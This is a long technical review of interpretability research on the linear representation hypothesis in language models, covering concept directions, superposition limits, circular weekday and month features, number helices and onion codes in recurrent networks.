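A shuffled vocabulary would be the natural baseline for the heat map. Shuffling removes the meaning but keeps the whitening and the shared words, so any value that remains after shuffling can be explained without concepts. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how much of the language and verb blocks comes from overlapping word lists. This baseline cannot show whether the small values reflect meaning, because a shuffled vocabulary gives small values too.

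Shared words can provide a sharper test if the concepts are separable. Pluralisation takes "album" to "albums" and capitalisation takes it to "Album", and the two are separable because "Albums" also exists. Both steps subtract the vector for "album", so random vectors give a cosine of 0.5, however many words a researcher averages over. Whitening a vocabulary of d + 1 words also gives exactly 0.5, whereas the cosine should be 0 under the theory. In a real model, differences between words would leave some overlap, but it should shrink as the list grows. If the part of each step common to all pairs is as long as the part specific to that pair, the cosine would be 0.25 for one word, 0.05 for ten and 0.01 for fifty.

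A fall towards 0 would rule out shared words as the explanation, but two real directions could still be orthogonal by chance. Testing whether whitening treats separable concepts differently requires directions that overlap before whitening, such as the direction from frequent to infrequent words in Llama-2. It also requires a comparison that is still missing, with directions for inseparable concepts and directions between random groups of words. These should have equally large ordinary cosines and no words in common. If whitening shrinks all the cosines alike, it is only evening out the space. If it brings the cosines for separable concepts close to 0 and leaves those for inseparable concepts well above 0, the causal inner product reflects something about meaning.

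## Why would training produce directions, and how many can fit?

Marconato and colleagues proved that whether the differences between word pairs are parallel depends on the probabilities a model has learned. An explanation of concept directions can therefore start from the statistics of the training text. Researchers have also looked for an explanation in gradient descent, the training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its prediction error.

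### A simplified world of binary concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Yibo Jiang, Goutham Rajendran and colleagues, including Veitch, uses a simplified version of language with m binary concepts. Each combination of their values is one word, so there are 2ᵐ words. A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the next word as royal but leaves its gender open. The probability of each word depends only on the fixed values and on the statistical links between concepts.

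One of their theorems concerns contexts that leave gender open. It assumes the model has learned the same odds of male against female in all these contexts and for every word pair, which is correct if the concepts are statistically independent. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two word vectors. Under the assumption, "woman" minus "man" has the same dot product with each of these context vectors as "queen" minus "king", so the two differences are identical within the subspace that the context vectors span. If gender instead depends directly on n other concepts, the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions.

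The theorem doesn't explain a gender direction when male and female words are equally common. The log-odds are then zero, so the part of each difference that lies in this subspace is also zero. Any gender direction must then come from the contexts that determine gender.

### How gradient descent lines up the differences

In the simplified world, a context that fixes gender as female gives "king" a probability of exactly zero. The softmax function never outputs zero, so training keeps raising the logit of "queen" relative to that of "king". Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training objective. Let f₁ be the vector of a context that fixes only that the word is female, f₀ the vector of one that fixes only that it is male, and Δ the difference between a female word and its male counterpart. Each word pair adds this amount to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

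exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts a multiple of f₀. The difference between "king" and "queen" and the difference between "man" and "woman" start at different random values, but training adds combinations of the same two vectors to both. These additions grow without limit and eventually become much larger than the starting values. In the limit, all the differences point in the direction that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin.

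That argument keeps the context vectors fixed. If training changes them too, the word differences and the context differences also line up with each other. The simplest case is the loss exp(−u · v), where u is a difference between words and v a difference between contexts. A step of gradient descent adds sv to u and su to v, where s is a small positive number. This multiplies u + v by 1 + s and u − v by 1 − s, so the sum grows, the difference shrinks, and u and v end up pointing the same way. If u starts at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1), a step with s = 0.5 moves them to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

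The full theorem covers all the word pairs of one concept. It assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. In the limit, the direction for measuring the concept is also the direction for changing it, so the concept is "matched".

Matching would also make unrelated concepts orthogonal. If gender and language are unrelated, the context-side step for language has a dot product of zero with the gender step between words, as in the lemma of Park and colleagues. If language is matched, its context-side direction is also its direction among words, so the gender and language steps between words are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. This could explain why the ordinary dot product worked better in Llama-2 than Park and colleagues expected. The softmax function does not favour any coordinate system, but gradient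 descent can, because it takes different steps in different coordinates.

### Simulations and a test on Llama-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the account on small artificial worlds with random dependencies between concepts. They sampled combinations of concept values, hid some of them and trained a model to predict the complete combination. The model was a pair of lookup tables, one for contexts and one for words, with no transformer layers. The results table gives average cosines between differences that belong to the same concept.

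| Simulation | Between word differences | Between context differences | Between word and context differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, every word and context | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| The same, with the Adam training algorithm | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some words and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
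| 12 concepts, some words and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The last two rows most resemble real language, where most combinations of concepts have no word of their own. The word differences stay nearly parallel, but the context differences do not, and the two match less closely. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have had too little training, or that the missing words may introduce misleading zero probabilities.

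In the simulations, different concepts had nearly orthogonal directions even when they depended on each other. Chance cannot explain this, because two random directions in seven dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.38 in absolute value. If large models behave the same way, near-orthogonal directions are not a sign that two concepts are separable.

For Llama-2, Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of contexts, which Park and colleagues had considered too hard to find. They took translated sentences from books in four language pairs, averaged the differences between context vectors for each language pair, and compared each average with the 27 concept directions among words. Each average was relatively similar to the word direction for the same language pair and to related language directions, and much less similar to the directions for unrelated concepts.

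They also used sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema, a reasoning test in which changing a word or two changes the meaning. For example, replacing "weak" with "heavy" in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" changes whom "he" refers to. The context difference and the word difference from the same sentence pair had an average cosine of 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs. So there is some connection, but a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of about 88 degrees, whereas the theorem predicts zero. Part of the gap may be noise, since a single pair of sentences can differ in more than one concept.

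The most important assumption is that some probabilities are exactly zero. Real texts rarely rule out a word completely, and "king" is a likely continuation of "She bowed to the". Suppose that, in a context that favours female words, "king" should still get 1% of the combined probability of "king" and "queen". The log-odds then only have to reach 4.6, and the growth that was supposed to outweigh the random starting values stops there. Even with exact zeros, the updates get smaller as the difference grows, so the length of the difference increases only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

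The theorems about gradient descent also treat one concept at a time and let every context vector vary freely, whereas a transformer computes its context vectors with shared weights. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theorems apply only to the last layer. The account plausibly explains parallel word differences, but matched directions in real models remain largely unconfirmed.

### Facts that often occur together

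The argument from gradient descent does not explain why some relations in real models are more linear than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied 24 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city. A relation is linear in their sense if one matrix W and one vector b turn the middle-layer vector s of any subject into the last-layer vector o from which the model predicts the answer:

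o ≈ Ws + b.

This is a weaker property than a shared direction. W can be any matrix, but the step from subject to answer is the same for every country only if W is the identity matrix.

They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, by averaging how the model's output responds to small changes in the subject's vector. They then tested these estimates by using them to edit subjects' vectors. For example, they changed the vector for "Miles Davis" to try to make the model say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work.

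Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and answer occurred in the same training sequence, and tested eight versions saved between 41 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. For GPT-J, they counted how many documents in the full dataset contained both.

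Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subject-answer pairs had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that reached this threshold early in training were likely to be linear already, so the length of training alone does not explain the pattern. Causality correlated more strongly with how often the pairs occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59).

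Rarer relations are less linear, but they can still have some linear structure. Lee and colleagues give country–capital as an example of a frequent, linear relation and company–CEO as a rare one with no linear representation. The second label is too strong, since company–CEO ranks fourth among five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, above star–constellation. Even for star–constellation, 44% of the edits worked in OLMo-7B, although the pairs had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

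The results for stars also show that a model can know facts without storing them in this form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression on the OLMo scores to predict how often names appear in GPT-J's training data. Its predictions were within a factor of ten for 65% of the answers, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's accuracy and confidence and 31% for always guessing the average. But for pairs of names, it barely beat the baselines.

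This evidence is correlational. Nobody retrained a model after making the frequent pairs rare, and rare relations can differ from frequent ones in other ways. For example, a capital rarely changes, but companies change their CEOs, so the training text may name several CEOs for one company.

### Symmetry in word statistics

Researchers have changed the training data for word vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result about models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The word vectors encode the strongest patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

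log [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)].

This number is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Korchinski and colleagues, who showed that vector addition can solve word analogies when these statistics come from weakly correlated hidden variables with discrete values, such as gender and number.

Suppose that being female triples a word's tendency to occur near "crown", for both English and French words. Because the entries are logarithms, the entry for "queen" is then higher than the entry for "king" by log 3, and "reine" is higher than "roi" by the same amount. If the effects of gender and language multiply like this for every neighbouring word, the step from male to female is the same in both languages.

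The new paper covers continuous hidden variables, such as the time of year. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle. They then removed every sentence in which two months occur together. The circle remained in word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions, because many other words also vary with the season and carry the same information.

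Direct co-occurrence could matter more for isolated facts than for broad concepts such as season, gender or language. That would reconcile this result with the finding that relations become linear when their two terms often occur together. Many other words link the months, while a company and its CEO may have little in common except the sentences that mention both. The two studies also used different kinds of models, so this explanation still needs a test.

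### More features than dimensions

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be orthogonal to one another. Llama-2's context vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and texts differ in far more than 4,096 ways. *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised a possible solution called superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This can work because only a few features are active in any one text.

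Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the internal vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If two are active at that strength, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 identifies the active features in both cases. But if all three are active at that strength, their vectors cancel out, and the internal vector is the same as if none were active.

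Garg and colleagues calculated how far this can go. They call features linearly represented if the internal vector is a weighted sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. The features are linearly accessible if each one also has a probe bᵢ whose dot product with h is within some error ε of zᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j.

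The second part is interference, which the probe picks up from other active features.

Let k be the largest number of features that can be active at once. For a fixed ε, the number of dimensions needed grows as follows.

| How features are read from the vector | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By any procedure, including non-linear ones | k log(m/k) | not part of their analysis |
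| By linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

These formulas leave out constant factors. The first comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover signals with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The two for linear probes are new. With either linear or non-linear reading, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But if the number of active features doubles, the number of dimensions that suffices roughly doubles for non-linear reading and quadruples for linear reading.

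The square arises because the errors from k active features can all shift a reading the same way. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must be smaller than μ = ε/k. For overlaps that small, random directions need a number of dimensions proportional to 1/μ², which equals k²/ε².

Garg and colleagues show that cleverly chosen directions cannot do much better. They consider the table of dot products between all probes and all representation vectors, which has at most d independent rows in d dimensions. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if d is too small. Applying the theorem to every sufficiently large group of features shows that each group contains a pair that interferes. There are enough of these pairs that at least one probe responds to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text that activates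 those k features makes that probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

Their proof for random directions includes the constants, so we can put numbers in. Directions with random coordinates meet the requirement with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

Suppose there are a million features, at most ten are active at once, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. Then μ is 0.05, and with δ = 0.01 the formula gives 800 × 32.2, or about 25,800 dimensions.

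| Possible features | Active at once | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 10 | 25,800 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 36,800 |
| 1 million | 20 | 103,000 |

Multiplying the number of features by a thousand increases the required dimensions by only 43%, but doubling the number of features active at once quadruples them. With Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee for a million features holds only when at most three are active at once.

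That guarantee covers the worst case, but random overlaps have different signs and mostly cancel. With 20 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error would be about 0.07, and an error of 0.5 would be extremely rare. A real model can therefore have many more features active at once than the guarantee allows, if occasional misreadings are acceptable.

For features to be linearly accessible, each probe must be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features, but the representation vectors don't need to be orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues prove this by adding a long vector λa* to every representation vector and another, λb*, to every probe, where a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the other vectors. With λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes, yet the probes still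 work. A feature's probe and representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. If all these vectors must have lengths close to 1, this geometry is impossible, and different features need nearly orthogonal directions.

### Are there atomic features?

If a model has more features than dimensions, the same internal vector can be a sum of feature vectors in many ways, so it is not obvious that any one list of features is correct. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which one list is correct. They assume that every internal vector is exactly a sum of at most K vectors from a dictionary of M directions, and that some procedure, linear or not, can recover the features from the sum. If the texts are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors with fewer than K features per text, and a dictionary with fewer than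 M directions must use at least 2K features for some texts. The members of the original dictionary are the atomic features.

Their example is a person who sees a tree by a pavement every day and invents a single word for the combination. The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own and needs a second word to cancel the pavement.

Peng and colleagues prove that, with an appropriate number of active features, a sparse autoencoder (a network that researchers use to find directions without labels) recovers the most common atomic features in its data even when it is too small to recover them all, and that a larger one recovers more. Earlier studies found that these networks learn different features when only the random seed changes, and that a broad feature in a small network can split into narrower ones in a larger network, which both seem to count against atomic features.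 Even so, the proof implies that features should persist as the network grows, that networks trained on different texts should share features, and that a broad feature that has split should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a text into a single vector. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

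- About 70% of the features in networks of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes.
- Between 26% and 59% of features matched across networks trained on different sets of texts. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the networks recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features became harder to find as the size grew and then returned.

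The return of broad features is the strongest of these results, because the usual view of splitting gives no reason to expect it. The comparison with principal component analysis is a weaker test, since that method must choose orthogonal directions that depend heavily on the data. Stable features also do not establish that every vector is exactly a sum of atomic ones, because the regularities of language could lead different networks to similar directions even if those networks also contained curved structures. The results come from embedding models, which do not predict the next word, so they may not carry over to the context vectors of a model such as Llama-2.

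### Can overlapping features have a causal inner product?

A causal inner product requires separable concepts to have exactly orthogonal directions, and no inner product on a d-dimensional space can make more than d non-zero vectors mutually orthogonal. Llama-2's representation space has 4,096 dimensions, so the model could not have a causal inner product if it had 4,097 concepts, all separable from each other and each with its own direction.

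If the three features in two dimensions are equally common and vary independently, their vectors have the same variance in every direction, so whitening leaves all the cosines at −0.5 instead of making the directions orthogonal. A different M could make two of the directions orthogonal, but if those two had equal length, the third would have a cosine of −0.71 with each.

The limit applies only to concepts that are all separable from each other. The three concepts French⇒German, French⇒Spanish and German⇒Spanish also fit into two dimensions, but no two of them are separable, so they don't constrain the inner product. A model can therefore have more than d concepts and still have an exact causal inner product.

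The inner product can be only approximately causal if a d-dimensional space contains more than d mutually separable concepts. Garg and colleagues' formula implies that a million directions can fit into 4,096 dimensions with the cosine between any two below 0.13. Steering one concept would then change any other by at most 13% as much as the one steered, if we measure all concepts on the same scale.

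The many small changes are still large in total. For m directions in d dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all of them, itself included, sum to at least m/d on average, which is 244 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each off-target change would typically be only 1.6% of the intended change, but their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) would be almost 16 times the intended change. A researcher who checked a few dozen concepts could easily conclude that the steering had no side effects.

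Superposition also weakens the case for the inverse-covariance formula. The formula's proof starts from d separable concepts whose directions form a basis, and with a million concepts there are many possible sets of d. The proof's assumptions cannot hold for all of these sets at once, because more than d directions would then have to be orthogonal. The published heat map for Llama-2 would look the same whether the model's separable concepts were exactly or only nearly orthogonal, so the tests on Llama-2 cannot distinguish the two cases.

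## Which features are not single directions, and what does that refute?

Some language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another circle. Moving forward one day at a time leads back to the starting day after seven steps, but repeated steps along a single direction never return to the start. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports both circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

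### Days and months in a circle

If the days lie on an ideal circle, with Monday as day 0 and day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points in nearly the opposite direction. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday's vector would move it back towards Wednesday.

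"Next day" cannot be a direction in the sense of Park and colleagues, however the days are arranged. The seven steps from one day to the next form a closed loop, so they add up to zero. They therefore cannot all be positive multiples of one non-zero vector, as the definition requires.

A two-dimensional feature is a counterexample only if it can't be split into two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breeds, which are mutually exclusive. The two coordinates of the weekday circle are not independent, because if the first is 1, the day is Monday and the second must be 0.

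Engels et al. searched for multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders, which tend to cover a circle with many similar directions. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the internal vectors from one group at a time, and scored how far each result was from being reducible to lower-dimensional features. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, years of the 20th century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

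To test whether models use the circles, they gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct, of 49 | Month questions correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, which would give 7 and 12 correct answers. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle from the vector at the day's name. They then changed those two values to another day's and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. In Mistral, they also tried other points in the plane and found that the answer depended on the angle. The circle therefore carries the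 information about the starting day that these models use.

### Numbers on a helix

Representations of numbers have a more complicated shape. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. It modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors. The weights are a and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the paper calls this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

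The circle with period 10 works like a clock face with ten hours. The numbers 7, 27 and 87 are all at 7 o'clock. To add 35 to 27, the model could turn the hand forward five hours, from 7 to 2, which is the last digit of 62. The part with period 2 alternates between two values, so it is an ordinary direction that separates odd numbers from even ones.

For the intervention, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with either the model's actual vector for the right number or an approximation of it. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. The table shows the largest average increase at any layer.

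| Problem | Actual vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix keeps 86% of the effect of the actual vector, more than the same number of principal components keeps. Removing the helix from the vector harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this causal role, so the result does not come just from fitting a flexible curve. But the last three rows suggest that GPT-J stores something else about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into the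 helix for their sum.

### Calendar sums without the calendar circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. A model could instead answer by moving halfway round the circle of months.

They located the sum at layer 18, in the vector at the question's last token. When they copied the relevant part of this vector from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from months questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum (14 in this example), or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never named a month. The model could compute the right sum even for questions it answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October.

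Their probes for addition found the same number features in questions about months, weekdays and hours. These features lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7, 12 or 24. In layer 18, 28 neurons accounted for most of that layer's effect on the answers, and switching them off reduced the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The circle for the answer appeared reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

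This limits what the earlier intervention shows. When Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month on its circle, the model's answer changed. That shows the model uses the position on the circle, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, so Mistral may work differently.

### Why features might form curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general account of these shapes. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999. An internal vector is then a sum over the features present in the text:

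h = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

Here ρᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is a unit vector that depends on the feature's value and lies in that feature's subspace. If each vᵢ is constant, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. If vᵢ varies, the vectors for all of a feature's values form its representation manifold, which may be a curve, a loop or a surface.

Their basic assumption is that a feature's values and their vectors correspond one to one and continuously. The manifold then has the same topology as the feature. Years should form a curve with two ends, dates within a year should form a loop, and a feature with seven separate values should form seven points.

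A curve also lets later layers compute more functions of a feature with a single dot product. Suppose a model stores a year's position within a century as a number z between 0 and 1 on a straight line. Any linear function of z rises steadily, falls steadily or is constant, so none can peak in the middle of the century. If the model stores the curve (z, z²) instead, a dot product with (1, −1) gives z − z², which peaks at z = 0.5.

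Modell and colleagues also explain when distance along the curve matches distance between values. Suppose that, for two nearby values a distance s apart, the cosine between their vectors u and v is about 1 − cs², for some positive constant c. For vectors of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v) ≈ 2cs²,

so the distance between u and v is about √(2c) times s. Adding up many small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the feature. The path from 1920 to 1940 should be twice as long as the path from 1920 to 1930, even if the curve bends so much that the straight-line distances are not.

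In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the vectors for years were in almost perfect chronological order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. This is evidence about where the vectors lie, but it does not show that GPT-2 uses the curve. The prediction about lengths also relies on cosines, so it requires coordinates in which angles are meaningful.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, whether or not the points between them represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of continuity in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested for continuity more closely in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Its main results, which are for Llama, favour seven separate states.

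Gupta and colleagues first moved the vector for the day around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had found smooth changes, but they had steered near the output. Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response at layer 28, where a change in the vector passes almost directly into the logits.

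They then looked for something that the gaps might represent:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour of a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.
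- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector mostly stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. At equal odds, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from web pages, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the vectors formed seven clusters.

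The steps in the output are weaker evidence than the search for meaning in the gaps. Much of the pattern came from the logits of the weekday names themselves, although some remained without them. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous features such as colour. The result is consistent with Modell and colleagues' account, in which a feature with seven values should form seven points.

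The 2026 studies of these shapes use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lee and colleagues list one study with a larger model, in which Lei and Cooper (2025) found a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. It is therefore unclear whether the circles and their uses carry over to the much larger models behind current chatbots.

### Onion codes

Circles and helices still give each feature its own subspace, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code in which features don't have their own subspaces, described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained recurrent neural networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard design, to repeat up to nine random tokens. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores everything so far in a single vector, which in these networks had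 48 to 1,024 dimensions.

The smallest networks used magnitude to separate positions. This is like storing the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7. Adding 0.2 changes the second digit from 7 to 9 and leaves the first alone. But no linear function can read the second digit, because it drops from 9 to 0 as the number increases from 1.9 to 2.0, then climbs back to 9 by 2.9. You have to subtract the first digit before you can read the second. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because you have to remove each layer to reach the next.

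In the networks, each token has a vector, which the network scales by an amount that depends on the token's position. To replace token A with token B, the researchers added the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for that position. In the simplest picture, the vectors that make this swap at the first and second positions point in the same direction and differ only in length. Adding a vector can therefore still change one item, although a linear probe cannot isolate it.

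They compared this intervention with two others. One assumes a separate linear subspace for each position, and the other assumes one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network repeated the edited sequence correctly.

| Dimensions | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
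| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

These interventions show that the small networks use the onion code. The larger ones have linear subspaces as well, which suggests that the onion code is a solution for networks with limited capacity. The networks all learned a single artificial task, so the result shows that neural networks can use such a code, but it is not direct evidence about transformers trained on text.

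### Linear without being one-dimensional

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Csordás and colleagues credit Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, with the view that directions are more central to the hypothesis than one-dimensionality.

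The weekday and month circles, the helix and the curve of years all fit the linear representation hypothesis if it allows features with several dimensions. This broader version is still a substantive claim, because any seven points fit into six dimensions and any 100 points into 99, whereas the seven days lie close to a plane and nine dimensions hold much of what GPT-J uses about 100 numbers. A linear probe with several outputs can still read such a feature, but adding one fixed vector no longer works for changing it, since "one day later" is a rotation.

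The onion code is different because the positions do not have separate subspaces. Calling the entire sequence one feature that occupies the whole space would make every possible code count as linear.

Given Gupta and colleagues' result, one could also reply that the weekdays are seven one-dimensional features, one for each spoke. The shift towards the centre in uncertain sentences would then be one day's feature weakening. This description works for reading and naming days, but it does not explain the calendar order. The directions also overlap, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours on an ideal circle, so strengthening Monday would also raise the readings for Sunday and Tuesday.

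### What would refute the hypothesis?

The weekday circle in Mistral is enough to refute the claim that all features are single directions, because an intervention showed that the model uses the circle. The circle in GPT-2 is weaker evidence, since the hypothesis concerns features that a network uses. If the claim allows subspaces of several dimensions, the circle no longer refutes it, but the onion code does, at least as a claim about all neural networks. Lewis Smith's wording, "all or nearly all", is harder to refute because it allows a few exceptions and nobody has a complete list of features to count.

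Failing to find a direction for a feature does not by itself refute the linear representation hypothesis. The word pairs for thing⇒part and relations that are rare in the training data may lack a shared direction because the model does not represent them consistently at all.

For the weak form, that some features are directions, even well-established exceptions are no threat. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition for one feature at a time. It requires a researcher to fix the model, the location of the vectors h(x) inside it, the distribution of texts x, and the feature. The feature includes its correct value y(x) for each text, a loss ℓ that measures the probe's errors, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that the average of

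ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))

over the texts is at most ε. The model also uses the representation if a specified intervention on h(x) changes the output in the way that the corresponding change in the feature should.

A researcher could test for the day of the week in Mistral 7B at layer 5, on the day's name, using the 49 weekday questions. Whether the feature counts as linear would still depend on how the researcher encodes the correct day. The table shows the best a linear probe could do if the vectors contained only an ideal circle.

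| Value the probe must give | Best linear result |
|---|---|
| The day's name, from seven scores | No errors |
| The cosine and sine of the day's angle | No errors |
| A number from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) | 66% of the variance, with a typical error of 1.2 days |

The same vectors therefore pass the test for two versions of the feature and fail it for the third if the tolerance is less than about a day. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the result depends on which version of the feature is tested, but the definition makes that choice explicit before the test. Under this definition, a circle can also count as linear, which is disputed, because W can have several rows.

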